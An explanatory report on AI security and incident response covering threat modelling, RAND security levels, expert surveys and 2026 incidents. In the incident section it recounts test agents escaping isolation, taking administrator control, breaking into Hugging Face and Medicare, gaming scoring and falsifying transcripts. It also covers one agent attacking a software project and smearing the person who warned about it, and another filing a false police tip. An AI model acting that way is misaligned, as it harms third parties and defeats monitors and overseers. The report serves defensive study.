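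In one example, an intelligence analyst with a Secret clearance asks an AI assistant to summarise 11 pages of handwritten notes from a Top Secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking. The assistant should suggest markings for a human to confirm, leave those lines out of the summary, and tell the analyst about the omission. Marking them all Top Secret would hide information unnecessarily. Marking them all Unclassified, or including them in the summary unmarked, could show the analyst Top Secret material, which would make the assistant an accidental insider threat.

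Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the assistant might have and would remove two: editing the notes to add markings, and writing summaries from unmarked lines. The assistant could still give the right response without these two. This applies the old security principle of least privilege, which is to give each user only the access the job requires. Pistillo and colleagues add a way to find excess access from evidence an agency can produce itself.

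The classification question is an illustration, however, and Pistillo and colleagues don't report testing a model on it. The method finds only the dangers that the test questions cover. They also acknowledge that a model may recognise that it is being tested, so the method is better suited to catching mistakes than deliberate deception. They present the method as an addition to fuller threat modelling.

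### Putting numbers on the risks

Some researchers want to replace words such as "severe" and "likely" with estimates of damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success, and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, the paper divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods.

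Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises both the number of attempts and the success rate by half, the expected damage rises to $45 million. A test that measured only the improvement in success rate would miss $15 million of that $25 million increase.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each risk without AI, then asked how the figures would change for an AI system with a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks. For one of the nine models, they put this question to nine cybersecurity experts in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, compare their reasons and then revise their estimates. They also had language models play the role of experts to produce estimates for many more cases. They then ran each model many times on a computer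 with values drawn from the estimated ranges.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage, and no single factor explained the increase across them. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable AI, which matters most for planning. The simulated experts often predicted smaller increases in quantities than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

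Numerical forecasts still have the advantage that events can prove them wrong. Murray and colleagues point out in their paper on the method that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase occurs, its makers know they need to correct it. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

They intend the method to cover loss of control too, but Carlucci and colleagues argue that this isn't yet possible. There is no established way to divide loss of control into measurable steps, no past catastrophe to estimate a base rate from, and no mature test of a model's inclination to misbehave. Carlucci and colleagues have the stronger case for now. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of how models get past restrictions, but not of how often that would lead to catastrophe.

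The invented lab should treat its own attack tree with similar caution. It can use the tree to compare two defences, but it shouldn't tell its board that the risk of theft is 20.5%.

### How experts rank the threats

When records are scarce, planners often consult expert panels. In Australia, Good Ancestors surveyed 64 specialists in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats. The experts judged how likely each threat was to cause at least moderate harm (at least nine deaths or A$20 million in damage) in Australia within five years. They separately judged how bad the harm would be if it happened. In the table, "likely" means a chance of at least 55%, and "high impact" means at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in damage.

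| Threat | Experts who considered harm likely | Experts who expected high impact |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI agents | 71% | 48% |
| AI agents exceeding their authority | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of models that anyone can download | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% |

The threats rank differently by likelihood and by severity. Unreliable agents are the most likely source of harm, and loss of control is the least likely. But 54% of the experts thought that a loss of control would be catastrophic, causing more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in damage, a higher share than for any other threat.

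The experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), a summary of the study, puts the chance of such harm at 40–50% within five years and the likely toll in Australia at 201 to 1,000 deaths, or A$2 billion to A$20 billion, a year. It gives loss of control a 10–20% chance and, using the British government's risk assessment as a benchmark, calls it comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. That comparison makes the AI estimate look firmer than it is because, unlike loss of control, pandemics have a long historical record.

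For the American survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues questioned people closer to government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, invited 350 people and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government. Asked for the top three threats AI poses to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation was next at 51%, followed by security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI, both at 39%.

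Misuse by adversaries may have ranked first partly because the category is broad, covering both biological and cyber weapons. The organisers also recruited through their professional networks, so the sample may contain too many people who already worried about AI. Respondents agreed much less about loss of control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed its model's attack on Hugging Face, so that disclosure can't explain the high figures.

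*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a larger Delphi study, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies carried on as usual, they put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power. With practical countermeasures, the estimate for the concentration of power was still 11%. The average severity scores of the top five risks differed by just 0.05 on a five-point scale, so their exact order means little.

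The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they didn't ask for a combined probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. For instance, a war between AI powers could involve several of these risks at once.

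The three panels agree that the misuse of dangerous capabilities belongs at or near the top of the rankings. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent studies, because the Australian and American surveys each have a lead author who also co-authored the Delphi study, and many of the Delphi study's co-authors served on its panel. A planner can reasonably use the rankings to decide which attack trees to draw first, but not to estimate the probabilities for a particular lab.

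### Setting priorities and revising the model

A planner who copied the Australian list could also overlook governments and company leaders. None of its five threats singles out either as the culprit, although the Delphi panel put concentration of power among the five most severe risks. To find missing actors, the planner can go through the assets one by one and ask what each of the five kinds of actor could do to them. Most of the answers will be unremarkable, but the exercise makes it harder to overlook the chief executive as a possible threat.

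The opposite failure is a list so long that nobody acts on it. Saeri and colleagues started from an earlier review that had collected 1,725 AI risks. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because the public record doesn't show how often things go wrong inside labs. That is sensible for outside researchers, but a lab can use its own incident records to rank hazards, and it has to choose among them because its budget is limited.

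The choice should depend on cost as well as risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that halving the risk of theft by insiders would cost the lab $10 million and closing the supply-chain route would cost $2 million. The first measure lowers the annual risk of theft by about 4.4 percentage points and the second by about 3.3. The lab gets more protection per dollar by starting with its suppliers, even though insiders are the greater danger. The threat model should also record which risks the lab has decided to accept, and who decided, so that a later planner doesn't mistake an accepted risk for an overlooked one.

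Even a good threat model goes out of date, sometimes overnight. When a lab gives its engineers a new model, the agent's behaviour changes at once, but the monitoring software is still tuned to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues propose that the lab must be able to detect that a model has outgrown its safeguards, and must then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing ones can cover. The invented lab could apply this rule by reviewing its threat model before every model upgrade and whenever the agent gains a new permission or the lab takes on a new supplier.

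Slow changes are harder to notice because no single event prompts a review. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to the rules, the time between an alert and a response, and the amount of AI-written code per human reviewer. A steady rise in any of these would suggest that the lab's assumptions no longer hold. The same figures would help an attacker find weak points, so Carlucci and colleagues recommend that labs publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

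## Choosing and reaching a level of protection

Once a lab knows who might attack it, it has to decide how strong an attacker to defend against. Defences that defeat a criminal gang may barely slow a foreign intelligence service, and those that might stop the intelligence service would change how everyone at the lab works. Labs and governments usually discuss this choice using the five security levels introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024).

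### How RAND built the scale

RAND researchers interviewed about 30 experts from frontier labs, the security industry and national-security agencies. They divided attackers into five classes by the people, time and money committed to a single operation, then defined each security level as the protection needed against one class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
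|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services, in standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

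A disgruntled researcher has much less money than a criminal syndicate but starts with legitimate access. RAND put the two in the same class because stopping either takes a similar investment. SL2 makes no provision for insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

To decide which defences each level needs, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins, and there are real cases of most of them. Experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with basic security. Defences against an attack first appear at the lowest level where the attack scored above 1 for that level's attackers. For example, if an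 attack scored 1 for amateurs, hackers and syndicates but 3 for an intelligence service, defences against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks were out of reach for everyone except states, so a company that has only faced criminals may have no defence against them.

The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence doesn't resolve this disagreement, because most state operations never become public. RAND is cautious about the top levels, saying that an SL4 system can "likely" thwart most of the operations it is meant to stop, but that one could only "plausibly" claim the same of an SL5 system.

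The scores also apply to one operation at a time, and a leading state can mount more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year. If a lab had a hypothetical 98% chance of stopping each one, there would still be about a 33% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded.

Each level adds to the requirements of the one below. SL2 is mostly good industry practice applied without gaps. At SL3, a lab limits access to the weights to fewer people, who must work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, while SL4 requires four and SL5 eight. RAND warns that a strong defence against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another.

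### Preparing for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. In March 2025, a group of engineers and security strategists founded the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with frontier labs, data-centre operators and government specialists. It aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029 and to enable a lab to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft, which adds requirements to ten families of controls in the catalogue that US government agencies use, including those for access, staff, suppliers and communications. The draft concentrates on facilities and hardware because they take longer to put in place than measures such as tighter password rules, which a lab can adopt in a week. A shielded building takes years to plan and construct, and chip makers settle a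 chip's security features long before they sell it.

Under the draft, all work on protected models happens on a network with no link to the internet. The rooms used for this work follow the US standard for handling intelligence secrets, with no wireless devices, no windows unless safety codes demand them, and at least two authorised people present at all times. The network contains smaller Weight Enclaves, each in a single building, where the machines that hold the weights run only code that the lab has tested and signed.

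A hardware limit on the data leaving an enclave protects the weights even if every alarm fails. Suppose the weights fill 5 terabytes and the enclave can send out at most 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights would take about 580 days, by which time the lab would probably have replaced the model. At 10 megabytes a second, it would take less than six days. The 100-kilobyte limit allows about 17,000 words of English a second, which is enough for a large research team but not for a public service with millions of users. The method works only while the weights are much larger than the output people need.

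This suits the draft's main purpose, which is to protect a lab whose models are close to automating AI research and would do their most valuable work inside the lab. But OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so a lab could need SL5 before its buildings are ready.

Some of the technology isn't ready either. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important. With this technique, a processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. According to Irregular, an AI security company, such hardware can also prove cryptographically which code it is running. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and that vendors didn't claim their commercial designs could withstand physical attacks.

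It is also unclear whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. Encrypted links between distant sites might not withstand attack by a state. Labs would then have to move large amounts of data between sites on physical media, which could rule out training one model across several data centres. The draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider, but leaves specific defences against it for later versions. The team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme.

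RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes something narrower that could be ready sooner, which is SL5 data centres for running models that a lab has already trained. Engineers would divide the system into strictly separate parts, connect them with devices that let data through in only one direction, and prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified. RAND says existing technology is good enough to build such centres.

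The change from 2024 comes largely from narrowing the task. The centres would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access, so RAND recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They are still a design, and RAND's next step would be detailed plans and prototypes. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, had argued for starting with small centres of this kind. One use would be to secure a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous only after training. Nevo expected full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars and to need public money.

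### Guarding ideas

Model weights are relatively easy to confine because they are so large, but the idea behind a better training method might fit on one page, and a page could leave the enclave in the example in a twentieth of a second.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to algorithmic insights. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one working model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief later trains, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

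Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors with the help of 20 experts. They took 38 from the earlier framework and added six, including surveillance of offices and information that former employees take with them. The experts worried most about people, who may give secrets away in casual conversation or at a conference. They also judged some attacks feasible even for amateurs, because they exploit the lab's mistakes and need little skill.

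The main defence is to divide secrets into compartments so that few people know everything. The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, apply this defence with increasing strictness. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the lab makes the compartments formal and bans personal devices from AI research. At ISL4, it separates the compartments with encryption, restricts foreign travel and reviews what employees publish. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments, the lab bans remote work on protected ideas, and it may need living quarters on site.

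A lab can choose different levels for weights and ideas, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its research. It should also consider how long each secret will last, since there is little point in building a compartment around a trick that competitors will discover within weeks. The most valuable ideas can also be hard to protect. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the key mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

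### What is known about the labs

Labs don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to rely on informed guesses and incidents. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was one specialist's impression from working with the companies, and it is now a year and a half old.

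Earlier incidents mostly involved research information. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the FBI. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors charged a Google engineer in 2024 with uploading more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups.

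On 30 September 2026, a specialist team searching an OpenAI conference room for surveillance equipment found a hidden audio recorder. OpenAI confirmed the discovery and dismissed an engineer, whom the FBI arrested on 9 October, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026).

Much of the rest is allegation. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports the FBI's claims that someone installed the device around 28 September, that the engineer had a similar one in his bag, and that he had asked an AI assistant about meeting rooms. OpenAI says it has evidence that he planned to plant more. No court has convicted him. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) notes that the complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. His Saudi nationality, which the attorney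 general stressed, is not evidence that a government sent him.

OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, though the investigation is continuing. RAND lists regular sweeps for hidden devices among its SL3 measures, so the discovery suggests that OpenAI was taking at least one of the measures that level requires. But the executive conference room had no security camera when someone installed the recorder.

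The same month, a start-up called Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems while taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outside researchers to report flaws. Its researchers tried for several days to get in through Anthropic's own software and failed. Its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral says they reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

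Anthropic confirms that Cathedral entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and saw contact details for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach weights or source code, and that Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The companies disagree about how significant the break-in was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

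Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government and benefits from alarming findings. But Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. According to Inc. Russia's summary of The Washington Post's reporting, he thinks Anthropic could have handled its outside software suppliers better. RAND's warning about uneven defences implies that a lab can strengthen its own software considerably and still be exposed through its suppliers.

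Both cases involved conversations and messages between employees, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expected labs to be most exposed. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reports that an Anthropic developer had resigned publicly in September, complaining that staff discussed critical work on Slack, an ordinary office messaging service.

The Cathedral case also points to a weakness in RAND's scale, which measures attackers in people, months and dollars. The agents and the human researchers took different routes, so this wasn't a fair comparison. Still, if agents keep getting better at such work, a small group may soon be able to mount attacks that used to require an intelligence service. A lab should therefore keep checking what each class of attacker can do, even if the labels stay the same.

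### Security and research speed

Stricter security slows research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless labs cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Thiergart pointed out that labs depend on many foreign engineers, that US security clearances take too long, and that few researchers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She also thought compartments as strict as those in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much.

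Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the experts disagreed less than they seemed to. Those who wanted strict measures generally admitted that the measures were expensive, and those who emphasised the expense generally didn't deny the need for them. The two groups disagreed about whether a given secret was worth the expense.

The SL5 draft reduces the burden of security by applying the strictest rules only to a small area. Nobody may write code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, but researchers can try out ideas more freely elsewhere on the isolated network, and AI-designed experiments can run there in confined environments.

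A lab can also prepare for SL5 without adopting it yet. Suppose, with invented figures, that making a new site ready for SL5 adds $500 million to its cost, and that working at SL5 slows research by a quarter. A lab that prepares the site pays the $500 million now but accepts slower research only if it later decides that a model needs the protection. It would then need six months to reach SL5, while a lab that hadn't prepared might need three years. The prepared lab still takes a risk by waiting, because switching to SL5 can't recover ideas that someone has already stolen.

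Nevo argues that companies left alone will spend too little on such preparation, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage and because a company that spends heavily loses ground to competitors that don't. As evidence, he cites Google DeepMind's published 2025 plan, which called for only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help cause mass casualties.

### Isolation and outside scrutiny

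Rules that keep spies out can also exclude people who would notice that a lab is being careless. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called a significant breach of trust, saying they had violated policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute the circumstances and worry about whether employees can still discuss safety openly. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right because the information is confidential, and at a lab that strictly limits who can see what, most colleagues couldn't judge either.

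Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at ISL2 and don't call for reviews of employees' publications until ISL4. A lab that adopted the reviews without the protection would be harder to spy on but also harder to hold to account.

A related weakness of the SL5 draft is that it lets the lab's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a facility meets the physical requirements, and either might be under pressure to open on time. Official standards don't yet fill this gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was still a draft for public comment in July.

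A lab can reduce this conflict by vetting a few outside evaluators, letting them test models and defences within the secure area, and allowing them to publish their conclusions without the details that would help an attacker. RAND already calls for elite external teams to test a lab's defences from SL3 upwards. Each evaluator would be another insider to watch, but would add little to the risk of theft if they worked through the same restricted software as the staff.

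### When rivals are only months behind

If anyone can download a nearly equivalent model within months, stealing the original gives a thief a lead of only those months. A lab can estimate the benefit of a security measure by multiplying three numbers: the reduction in the chance of theft, the length of the lead in months, and the value of each month. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme costing $100 million a year cuts the annual chance of theft from 20% to 5%, and that each month of lead is worth $200 million. With a six-month lead, the expected benefit is 0.15 × 6 × $200 million, or $180 million, which is more than the programme costs. With a two-month lead, the benefit is only $60 million, which is less than it costs.

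The lead in this calculation should be the time the thief would otherwise have needed to match the stolen model. Public comparisons usually set open-weight models against the best released ones, which leaves out the stronger models that labs haven't released. A spy with lasting access could also take each new model as the lab finished it, and would then never fall behind.

The value of a month's delay also varies. As in the hospital example, even a short delay can give defenders time to make repairs, a benefit that doesn't appear in the lab's accounts. Each month would also matter more if AI were automating much of AI research. But as RAND notes, once a lab has published a model's weights, guarding its remaining copies achieves nothing. Secrecy is therefore most valuable for unreleased models and long-lasting methods, and least valuable for a released model that open models are about to match.

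Thiergart argues that security would still matter if China caught up completely, because each side would have more reason to sabotage the other. In a close race to automate research, a side set back by weeks might never recover. A lab can therefore have good reason to protect a model from tampering even when its secrets are worth little. Some strategists object, however, that data centres too well protected to sabotage would weaken deterrence.

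### What the field would do first

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to identify where effort would do the most good. The researchers refined the results in a workshop and ranked the proposals separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. These were the top six on each list.

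| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | Public hub for AI security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing of threat and incident information | Specifications for top-tier adversarial testing |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
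| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models for AI that attacks its own systems |
| 6 | Public-private security partnerships | Sharing of threat and incident information |

Auditing of AI companies ranked seventh for importance, followed by tamper-proof hardware for storing weights. Information sharing ranked near the top for both importance and cost-effectiveness. Risk management for agents ranked fourth for cost-effectiveness and tenth for importance.

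The panel was small, and some of the researchers have a financial interest in the results. Three of them, who helped to design the study, work for Irregular, which sells adversarial testing and auditing. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Nevo also helped write the 2024 scale, the levels for ideas and this study, which limits how much the ranking supports RAND's other work.

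Even so, the cost-effectiveness list is useful to a lab that can't afford SL4 or doesn't need it yet. A lab can write an incident plan without waiting for a new building or chip, and it needs a plan at every level because even SL5 isn't meant to stop every attack.

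## Detecting and responding to AI incidents

Security engineers assume that some defences will fail, so they also plan how to notice a failure (detection), stop it from spreading (containment), repair the damage (recovery) and prevent a repeat (learning). In 2026, AI agents broke into or misused outside systems several times, and the organisations running the agents had to take these steps with real victims involved.

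### Who does what

Detection begins with software that monitors for unusual activity, such as an agent contacting a website it has no reason to visit. The software alerts a responder on duty, who decides whether something is wrong. Employees and outsiders also need a simple way to report problems, and someone must read their reports.

The same responder starts containment by stopping the agent, cutting its network access and cancelling its passwords, without waiting for a manager's approval. The responder should also save the logs before anyone wipes a machine, because investigators will need them. Meanwhile, the lab's leaders tell any outside organisations the incident affects, so that they can protect themselves and are less likely to mistake an agent's intrusion for an attack by a foreign state.

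To recover, engineers rebuild the affected systems from clean copies and replace every password or key the intruder might have seen. Someone other than the team waiting to resume work should approve the restart. Investigators then work out why the defences failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation and healthcare record accidents and also near misses, which can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone.

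The hardest decision is often whether to act on an ambiguous alert. Suppose, hypothetically, that one alert in 50 is real, that stopping an experiment needlessly costs a lab $200,000, and that ignoring a real incident costs it $50 million. Stopping for all 50 alerts wastes $9.8 million on the 49 false ones but avoids the $50 million loss. The lab should therefore stop every time, provided that repeated false alarms don't lead its responders to take later alerts less seriously.

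### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, and OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities. Some agents received tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

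According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal network led its staff to some stolen passwords. Hugging Face recognised them on 20 July, and only then did OpenAI know that its own agents were responsible for the attack, a week after Hugging Face had stopped it.

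OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised in the software store, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the software store offline, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store and let the tests resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

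The monitoring tool had worked in June, but nobody put the evidence together. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI's recovery was also incomplete. On 19 July, agents using a different model found a key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access.

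OpenAI has since adopted a rule much like the one in the invented example. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically when nobody responds. It says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this judgment. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, agents had falsified small parts by making one command look like another. A monitor that reads transcripts therefore needs a second record that agents can't edit.

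### Medicare, a software project and a police website

The breach in Australia took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to 19 June, Australian time. The agent read non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. OpenAI attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

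The notice was an email to an inbox for public tips, and the agency that runs Medicare's systems didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email arrived. The government had also failed to detect the intrusion on its own, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

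Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was much quicker to notice its own incident. Its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a public software project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student in Texas warned the project's maintainer, and that the agent used a second account to try to discredit him. The agents' activity began on 25 July. AISI says its security monitoring flagged suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

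The false police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that was inventing and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely claiming to have seen someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. The website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

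| Incident | Time to detection | Time to disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day to Hugging Face, 1 day to the public | OpenAI adopted the 30-minute pause rule |
| Medicare | About 54 days | 29 days to the agency | Australia plans compulsory reporting and an AI regulator |
| AISI | Up to 3 days | 7 days to the public | AISI stopped all related tests |
| Police tip | 72 days | 9 days to the police | Anthropic ended the automated test and added a check to future ones |

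AISI was fastest because it was watching network traffic while the test ran. In the two slowest cases, most of the delay came before the company knew anything had happened. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and reports that the earliest incidents it found dated from April. It has since added software that, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, is meant to block an attempted escape before the command runs, end the task and alert a person.

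### A duty to report

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that reporting such breaches was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it (CNA, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) had already proposed a US law in detail, taking as its starting point what other dangerous industries have to report.

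Ortega calls a sector "security-critical" if it poses extreme risks to national security, with a worst case that could kill thousands of people in a short time. Nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens qualify. Ortega argues that frontier AI does too, because of the risks of misuse and loss of control. The rules for the other sectors should therefore be good models for AI.

The comparison is weaker for recognising danger early. Because engineers understand how a reactor melts down, nuclear regulators can list the safety systems whose activation a plant must report, but no comparable list exists for AI.

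Ortega proposes that each developer set out in advance what would count as a warning. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the model doesn't pose a serious threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in the document would be an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. If the developer then discovered a user getting the model's help to attack an electricity substation, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours.

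The definition gives responders more specific guidance than the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. But it gives developers an incentive to make as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case and require broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

After a report, the agency could coordinate an emergency response, for instance by warning grid operators. It could then demand logs, documents and access to the model to find the cause. Finally, it could order changes at every relevant developer, including those that hadn't had an incident.

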